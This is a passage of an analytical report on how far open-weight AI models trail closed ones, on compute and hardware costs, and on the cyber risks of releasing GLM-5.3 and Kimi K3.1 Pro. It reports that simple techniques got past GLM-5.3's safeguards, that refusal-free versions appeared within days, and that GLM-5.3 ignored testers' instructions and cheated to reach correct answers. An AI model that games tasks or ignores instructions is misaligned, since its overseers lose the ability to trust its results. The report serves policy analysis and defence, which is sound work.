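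Much of the difference between estimates for hacking also comes from the choice of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from the release would make the lag about two months shorter.

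That would be close to what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also put models in a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep working through a long plan.

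The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 as well. It used a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, which lets CAISI compare models that took different tests. On its scale, 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent success rate to about 91 percent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

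CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, while the estimates by Raschka and Epoch AI suggest the opposite. The three studied different models at different times, and there isn't enough evidence to say that open-weight models are further behind in one than in the other.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can finish, measured by how long a person would need for it. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

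#### Is the lag shrinking?

In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If the trends for open-weight and closed models both continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Such forecasts are fragile. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend of one popular index until the lag disappeared, which gave the date in the title. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had also averaged 18 tests, which gave a steadier lag of just under five months.

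Longer records show no clear trend in the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, but Meta's Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* rescales the scores for each period, because a test that separated models in 2023 is now too easy to tell them apart.

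Chips don't explain all of the lag either. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American developers keep their strongest models closed, so the lag depends on which developers publish their weights as well as on who has the most computing power. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be if the United States sold them any chip they wanted.

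### Do test scores flatter open-weight models?

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers may tune their models to popular tests. Either would make a model look more capable than it is on new work. CAISI used public tests and one that it keeps private.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
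| Fixing faults in real programs (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The mathematics test is now too easy to show any lag. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public programming test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. The results of the two programming tests may differ partly because rewriting a whole program is a different skill from fixing one fault.

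A wider comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a similar pattern across 17 tests, eight of them private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and research design. No model did all of them well enough, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

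Other problems make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated their ability because it did not adapt its setup to them. When CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use, so a fixed budget buys more attempts. A long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and V4-Pro did worse in that network than a mid-sized Claude model seven months older.

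The private tests probably better predict how well a model will do unfamiliar work. On such work, the lag could be closer to eight months than to three.

#### Unreleased models

Raschka dates a closed model from its public release, although its developer may have had it for months. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was four months behind at its own release instead of two. Epoch AI makes the same point about its four-month average, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Chinese developers also have private versions before they publish, so only the difference between the two delays affects the comparison between laboratories.

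The measured lag could even shrink if American companies became more cautious and kept their best models for internal use. The public frontier would then stop advancing and open-weight models would soon match it, while the real gap between laboratories grew.

The public lag matters more to people who defend computer systems, because they can prepare only with models they can use. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag measures how old the matched capability is, and doesn't predict how long it will take to match today's best model. In July AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April, but they soon did. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude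 Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights about five months after the closed model came out.

### How better algorithms use up a lead in chips

Up to 2023, the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year. Newer models suggest that this trend has continued. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023, and gives it a score of 126 on its general index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scores 146. A fivefold reduction in 33 months is a factor of 1.8 a year, but the rate for equal performance must be higher because DeepSeek-V3.2 is much better than GPT-4. Part of its improvement comes from reasoning at length before answering,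 which moves some of the computation from training to use.

Suppose a leading company has R times as much computing power for training as a follower. Algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor a each year, and the follower's own supply grows by a factor g. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after:

delay in months = 12 × log R ÷ log (a × g)

With a at 2.8, the delays are:

| Leader's advantage | Follower's supply stays the same | Follower's supply grows 2.5 times a year |
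|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 19 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 14 months |
| 25 times | 38 months | 20 months |

The last column uses the growth rate that Bogaart and colleagues give for new AI computing capacity worldwide. The delay rises slowly because each doubling of the leader's advantage adds the same number of months. To maintain a constant lead, the leader has to keep increasing its own supply.

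In practice, followers have caught up faster than this. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, so the formula predicts a delay of 15 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of error. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, but even a fourfold advantage would predict a delay of more than eight months. A follower knows which approach worked, can read published research, and can learn from a stronger model's answers.

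The formula also assumes that every saving works equally well for everyone. Some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a group with few chips may not get the full benefit.

A lead in chips can therefore keep a country or company ahead, but it can't keep a particular capability scarce for long. At a rate of 2.8-fold a year, the computing power needed to match GPT-5 falls 22-fold in three years, to less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, argues that restricting chip sales gains American companies a handful of years, and it calls computing power the deciding factor in the race. Those views are compatible if the race is about who has the best model and can run the most copies. The date when a second or third developer catches up matters more for a model that can help someone make a weapon.

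### What it takes to run a large open-weight model

The memory needed for a model's weights is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, and the published file is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file takes at least twelve of them. The chips also need memory for intermediate results from every conversation in progress. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a company would probably use two servers, which have 2.26 terabytes between them and would leave about 700 gigabytes for those results.

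| Model size | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Minimum hardware, before working memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 10 H200 chips |
| 975 billion | 488 GB | 4 H200 chips |
| 276 billion | 138 GB | 1 H200 chip |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB of shared memory |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | A home computer with a good graphics card |

At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. This is a small expense for a company, a state or a successful criminal group, but it would stop most individuals from running Kimi K3 continuously. Someone willing to accept very slow answers can avoid some of the cost by keeping most of the weights in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper.

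Most users don't need to rent a whole server. Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, so thousands of customers share the cost of the chips. Even serious tasks can be cheap. For example, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a computing cost of about $1,000 for each working attack on a web browser. A hosting company can screen requests, but a customer who rents chips directly can run a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

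Smaller models, often distilled from large ones, weaken the barrier further. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes more than thirty laptops due this autumn that can run models with about 120 billion weights. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If a large open-weight model takes about four months to match a closed one, the need for expensive hardware delays home users by at most another eight months. A small model can match a large one's average score and still be worse at rare or difficult tasks, so the delay may be longer for the most dangerous uses.

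### Controlling compute after release

Some supporters of chip controls argue that compute is the one input a government can still control once a model's weights are public, because chips are physical objects. Cloud providers can also refuse customers, cut them off, or report them to the police.

Limiting access to chips helps more against harms that require many of them. If two eight-chip servers can run 100 AI agents at once, someone who wanted 10,000 agents to attack companies around the clock would need 1,600 chips, which would cost about $3.5 million a month at the same assumed rent. A cloud provider could notice such a customer, especially if the law required it to check identities. No practical limit on chips would stop someone who wants a single answer about making a pathogen, because that takes only a few minutes on hardware that thousands of ordinary businesses use.

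Present controls are designed to keep chips out of Chinese data centres, not to deal with either case. Ferrari says it is unsettled at best whether they apply to a Chinese model already running on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas. Most people who could misuse an open-weight model live in countries where chips are legal to buy and rent. Customer checks would be a better tool, but a provider that rents out bare chips usually cannot see what a customer runs on them. An attacker could also split the work among several providers or move to a country without such checks.

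Governments can also control things other than compute. Someone trying to make a pathogen may need to order DNA from a supplier that can screen the order, and a hacker needs software with flaws that its owner has not fixed. Screening orders and fixing flaws work whether the attacker uses a small model on a laptop or a large one in a data centre, and nobody needs to know which model it was.

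## Releasing a model with strong hacking skills: GLM-5.3

In late August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, after limiting the model to selected defenders for about two weeks. In one test of attacks on web browsers, GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability.

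A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code or data that uses the flaw, for example to take over a computer. Building a working exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws only make a program crash. A defender can often fix a flaw without writing an exploit, but an attacker needs one.

### From restricted access to public weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic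 expected other models to gain this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start.

Another American company, OpenAI, caught up within weeks. The UK's AISI found that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still screen requests and close accounts. In June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking. Baptista and Chen, who covered GLM-5.3 for Reuters, describe Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 that lacks those safeguards and that only vetted organisations may use.

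Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, so the improvement came from later training. Z.ai called the new hacking skills "emergent", which usually means nobody trained for them directly. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

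Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to chosen security partners. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model gets those functions without applying. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

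Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require for their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had responded on 17 August, before the weights came out, by publicly warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

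### Z.ai's own scores

Z.ai published its test results with the announcement. They look very different depending on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

In CyberGym, a model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A high score shows that the model understands code well, but the description gives it information it would otherwise have to find itself. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical analysis, cites a result from the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which an AI search for unknown flaws produced 759 crashes. Manual checking reduced these to 9 confirmed new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes.

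ExploitBench tests a model through the stages of building an exploit, so it comes closer to measuring the skills an attacker needs. GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on it. GLM-5.3 also trailed on the timed test, completing 58 percent as many tasks as Mythos 5 in the first two hours and 53 percent as many after six hours, so extra time helped Mythos 5 more.

GLM-5.3 was a large improvement over other open-weight models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The US testing centre CAISI had measured Kimi K3, which was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, at 32 percent. CAISI and Z.ai may have set up the test differently, but that probably does not explain the whole rise from 32 to 54 percent in about six weeks.

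GLM-5.3 also improved at programming. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that an independent test of difficult software projects ranked it second, behind Fable 5, in one configuration. A model that understands how a large program works can use that understanding to repair or attack it.

### What outside evaluators found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found that the model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues quote this finding in their report, which came out twelve days later.

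Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 try to build working exploits for a web browser. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2 and 13.7 percent. Chance could easily produce that difference in samples of this size, so the test does not show that either model is better. Mythos Preview was more than five months old by then, which explains how GLM-5.3 could nearly match it and still be far behind Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own results.

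The attacks were cheap. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), Anthropic found that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure covers one successful run and excludes the cost of failed attempts. If every attempt cost the same and Flash matched the full model's success rate in the browser test, about one in eight, each success would cost about $167. That is still a small fraction of what a skilled person would charge for the work.

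In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Versions of GLM-5.3 that no longer refused requests were public within days of its release.

#### How far to trust the results

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) places Anthropic's report in a wider dispute between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants caution about open models, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more of them. Anthropic also chose the techniques for testing the safeguards. It knows its own models' weaknesses and has had time to fix them, so a fair comparison of the two companies' safeguards would need techniques chosen by an outsider.

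Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 are unusually easy to check because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the tests. They cannot do the same with Mythos Preview.

Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's tests confirm Anthropic's conclusions. CAISI has no model to sell, but it is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival. It had already found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with exploit development, which also supports Anthropic's conclusions about safeguards. Z.ai's published scores for hacking ability are broadly compatible with both American assessments. Z.ai and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether a model with that ability should be public.

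Two later evaluations tested different skills. Irregular, an AI security testing company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that each required a chain of attacks. The model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). "At least once" is a generous standard, since a failed attempt on a real network may alert the victim. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

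In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored Irregular's instructions. It also cheated to get some correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This makes the model less dependable for criminals, but it is also a problem for companies that use it to search their own networks for flaws and need it to stay within limits.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That matches the improvement Z.ai had reported on ExploitBench.

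### What the two head starts bought

Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had a little over 140 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. A few contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, but criminals generally could not get it.

Not all 10,000 discoveries depended on the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Glasswing therefore deserves less credit, and an open model with the same skills adds less danger, because a determined attacker could have found those bugs with other tools.

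A flaw also remains dangerous after a defender finds it. Someone has to write a fix, and users have to install it. The value of a head start therefore depends on how long all this takes:

days exposed = days to find + days to fix + days to install − head start

Suppose that finding a flaw takes defenders 30 days, fixing it takes 60, and most users need another 90 to install the fix. With no head start, attackers could exploit the flaw for up to 180 days after they get the model. A head start of 140 days cuts that to 40, while 14 days cuts it only to 166. Attackers also need time to find the flaw, so the real exposure would be shorter.

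Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Nankai, and to security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews reports that the tests uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, while Axios describes them as high or critical. The difference matters because many medium flaws are not worth an attacker's trouble.

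Z.ai listed these discoveries, more than 2,400 in total, on a public website the day it announced the model, so they did not result from the two-week delay. It credited them to its GLM models in general. The delay gave software makers two more weeks to fix what Z.ai had already reported to them. By comparison, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a maker 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details.

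Z.ai also offered free scans to open-source maintainers, which could help projects too small for Glasswing. The offer did not depend on the delay either, because Z.ai could keep running scans after it published the weights. The other purpose of the two-week delay was to strengthen the safeguards, but Anthropic's results suggest that this work had little lasting effect.

Z.ai could have helped defenders more by delaying the release until 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model with strong hacking skills, came out. Defenders would have gained about ten more weeks, several times what they got. Waiting beyond that would have helped them much less. But Z.ai would have given up ten weeks of attention and customers, and it could not have been sure that nobody else would publish first.

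### Does open release help defenders more than attackers?

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. In its announcement, it argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield".

The best evidence for this comes from Hugging Face. When the company investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports. Investigators have to work out what malicious code does, and a filter may not be able to tell their requests from an attacker's. An open-weight model also lets them keep the details of a breach on their own computers. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt such a model to their own systems and depend less on a few providers.

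Open release also reaches people no company would think to invite. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain critical software, but a hospital, a small water company or a volunteer programmer can have vulnerable software too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Attackers get the same advantages, including privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe discusses the weaker GLM-5.2 and describes a criminal economy in which different groups specialise in getting access, moving money and selling tools. Most of this economy isn't held back by any single task, but Saxe expects private AI agents to make many tasks a little easier, so that one person could manage a team of hacking agents through a whole break-in, checking on them occasionally.

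Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. When the developers of an open-source program publish a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw, which puts users who have not installed the fix in more danger than before. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. If AI helps defenders publish thousands of extra fixes, it also reveals more flaws that attackers can use against people who are slow to update.

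The balance of risk and benefit therefore probably differs between organisations. A large cloud company can test and install a fix in hours, and may well be safer when everyone has strong models. A factory with old equipment may be unable to install fixes at all, so it gets most of the added risk and little of the benefit.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. That is probably right about the long run, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. But restriction can still help because securing systems takes time, and the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders a chance to do some of that work.

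### Attacks since the release

A few weeks after the release, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. He expected more incidents but described the increase as an acceleration of existing trends.

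Researchers then disclosed many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software within a short time, a period some people in the industry called Black October. Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by his argument, but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Security teams were under strain, and the number of reported attacks had risen.

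The surge in new vulnerabilities is ambiguous evidence. Somebody reported each one, often so that others could fix it, and defenders with good AI tools would produce this kind of surge. It doesn't show whether attackers found the flaws first, or which models anyone used to find them.

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists breaches in the weeks before 30 November, including the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and calls this the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. The list mixes attacks with ordinary failures, such as a router upgrade that grounded flights, and does not connect any of the incidents to GLM-5.3. Researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but that attack took place before Z.ai published the model's weights.

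Investigators have thus not publicly traced any serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is limited evidence of safety, because a model that runs on an attacker's own computer leaves no record with its developer, and the victim sees only the attack. To link an attack to the model, investigators would usually need to seize the attacker's computer or find an accomplice who talks, which can take years.

Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. To do harm with it, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site before they updated their browsers, and then make use of the stolen files. These steps are one reason a powerful model can be public for months without an obvious disaster, but AI agents are getting better at them.

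### A framework for deciding what to release

Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for such decisions in November 2026. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, and it uses the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The framework has six stages, from identifying risks to assigning responsibility for them, and adapts each one to a model that the developer can't take back.

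To judge how much risk a release creates, Tse and colleagues use four dimensions.

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people use the model, and who oversees it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

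The first three create risk, and a release crosses the threshold when their combined risk exceeds what the fourth can handle. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula, so two careful developers could reach different answers about the same model. The answer can also change over time, because releasing a model becomes safer once most people have installed fixes for the flaws it can find.

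#### Why thresholds are lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because filters and account checks protect only hosted models.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so 50 succeed. If the same model were public and nothing stopped anyone, all 1,000 would succeed, which is 20 times as many. Total harm would stay the same only if each success did a twentieth as much damage. The real ratio depends on how good the hosted safeguards are. If they stopped only half of the misuse, the ratio would be two.

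The framework also changes what a developer should test. A developer can reasonably test a hosted model as part of the whole service, including the filters. With an open-weight model, the developer should assume that a well-resourced group will remove the safeguards and train the model further, and should measure what the model can do after that. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people to groups with resources like a developer's own, and an open release reaches all of them.

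#### Why it leaves out loss of control

The framework covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people cannot correct or stop. Tse and colleagues left it out because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than it is for a closed model. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

Recent events give them some support, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on closed models. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model's internal workings for signs of dangerous behaviour. But a developer that discovers such behaviour after release can switch off a hosted model, not copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions, a mild example of a fault that Z.ai can now correct only in later versions. The lack of evidence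 leaves this risk uncertain, but that seems a weak reason to ignore it when release is irreversible.

The omission is also only partial, because the framework adopts its red lines, or unacceptable outcomes, from an earlier framework for all advanced models, and these include loss of control. A developer following the newer framework would therefore have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one of those lines, but would get no advice on how publishing the weights affects the risk of loss of control.

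### Applying the framework to GLM-5.3

| Dimension | GLM-5.3 at release |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anyone may run it in any country, and nobody oversees private use |
| Threat source | All four kinds of user, since ordinary users can download a version that others have modified |
| Enabling capability | Close to Mythos Preview at browser exploits, and behind Mythos 5 |
| Societal resilience | Defenders had found thousands of flaws, but many users install fixes slowly |

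The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as releasing the model in stages or limiting it to approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

In August, Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model by giving partners access first. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of choosing the right release channel, and say that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But starting in the yellow zone doesn't justify a later full release. The framework allows full release in the green zone, where the risk has to be acceptable even if someone removes the model's safeguards.

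Z.ai would therefore have needed to show that GLM-5.3 without its refusals posed an acceptable risk. The framework recommends a test for this, in which the developer retrains its own model for harmful purposes and compares the result with what is already available. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's release statement for GLM-5.3 but report no such test. Z.ai may have done one privately. Without the results, outsiders can confirm that Z.ai followed a staged procedure but not that the model passed such a test.

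How much risk GLM-5.3 added also depends on which model it is compared with. Fable 5 was already on sale and was better at building exploits, so a developer could argue that GLM-5.3 added little. However, Fable 5 comes with safeguards that Anthropic can monitor and improve. An attacker who wanted to avoid being seen would care most about models they could run privately. The closest one already available was Kimi K3, which was much weaker on ExploitBench, so by that comparison GLM-5.3 added a good deal of risk.

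Z.ai's earlier tests would also have soon been out of date. Under the framework, developers should test again after any important change in training, even if the base model is the same. GLM-5.3 shows why, since new training raised its exploit score to more than double GLM-5.2's in about two months.

On the public evidence, GLM-5.3 belonged in the yellow zone when Z.ai published it. A developer following the framework literally would have kept the weights private for longer, offered the model through its own service and to approved defenders, and published the weights after more of the flaws had fixes. The lack of any known disaster since August suggests that the red zone would have been too strict. Alternatively, Z.ai could have made the weights less useful to attackers before release, which requires safeguards that survive further training.

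## Building limits into weights before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

A developer that wants to publish a model can try to leave a dangerous skill out of the weights. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and published on 4 November. The company removed material about cyberattacks from part of the training but kept ordinary programming material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's own hacking test, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

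### What the cuts removed

The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each one, the model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code it chose. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The cuts reduced the new model's improvement over Kimi K3 from 57 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

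| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 | Estimated success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 | 54% |

All four scores fit a test with 21 tasks, although 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, a difference that chance could easily explain. The improvement over Kimi K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to explain that way. The results are good evidence that the new training made the model much better at hacking, but weak evidence that the cuts made it worse.

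The last column assumes that every task was equally hard and that every model had three attempts. The score is 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance of success per attempt. On these assumptions, the released model would need four or five attempts to do as well as the uncut version did in three. The extra attempts are a small obstacle for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software.

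Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security content in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in the later trial-and-error training, and removed both. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, though training it on security tasks comes close. He also thinks the new model has the same base as Kimi K3. If so, the first stage of its training, which the cuts did not affect, probably included a lot of text about hacking. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish skill gained from that text from skill gained from general programming practice.

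*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As with GLM-5.3, though, attackers who want privacy would compare it with other open-weight models. On Moonshot's test, after the cuts, it scored just below DeepSeek's open model. In AISI's simulated networks, however, it was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, so it probably gave such attackers something new.

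### Why refusals are easy to remove

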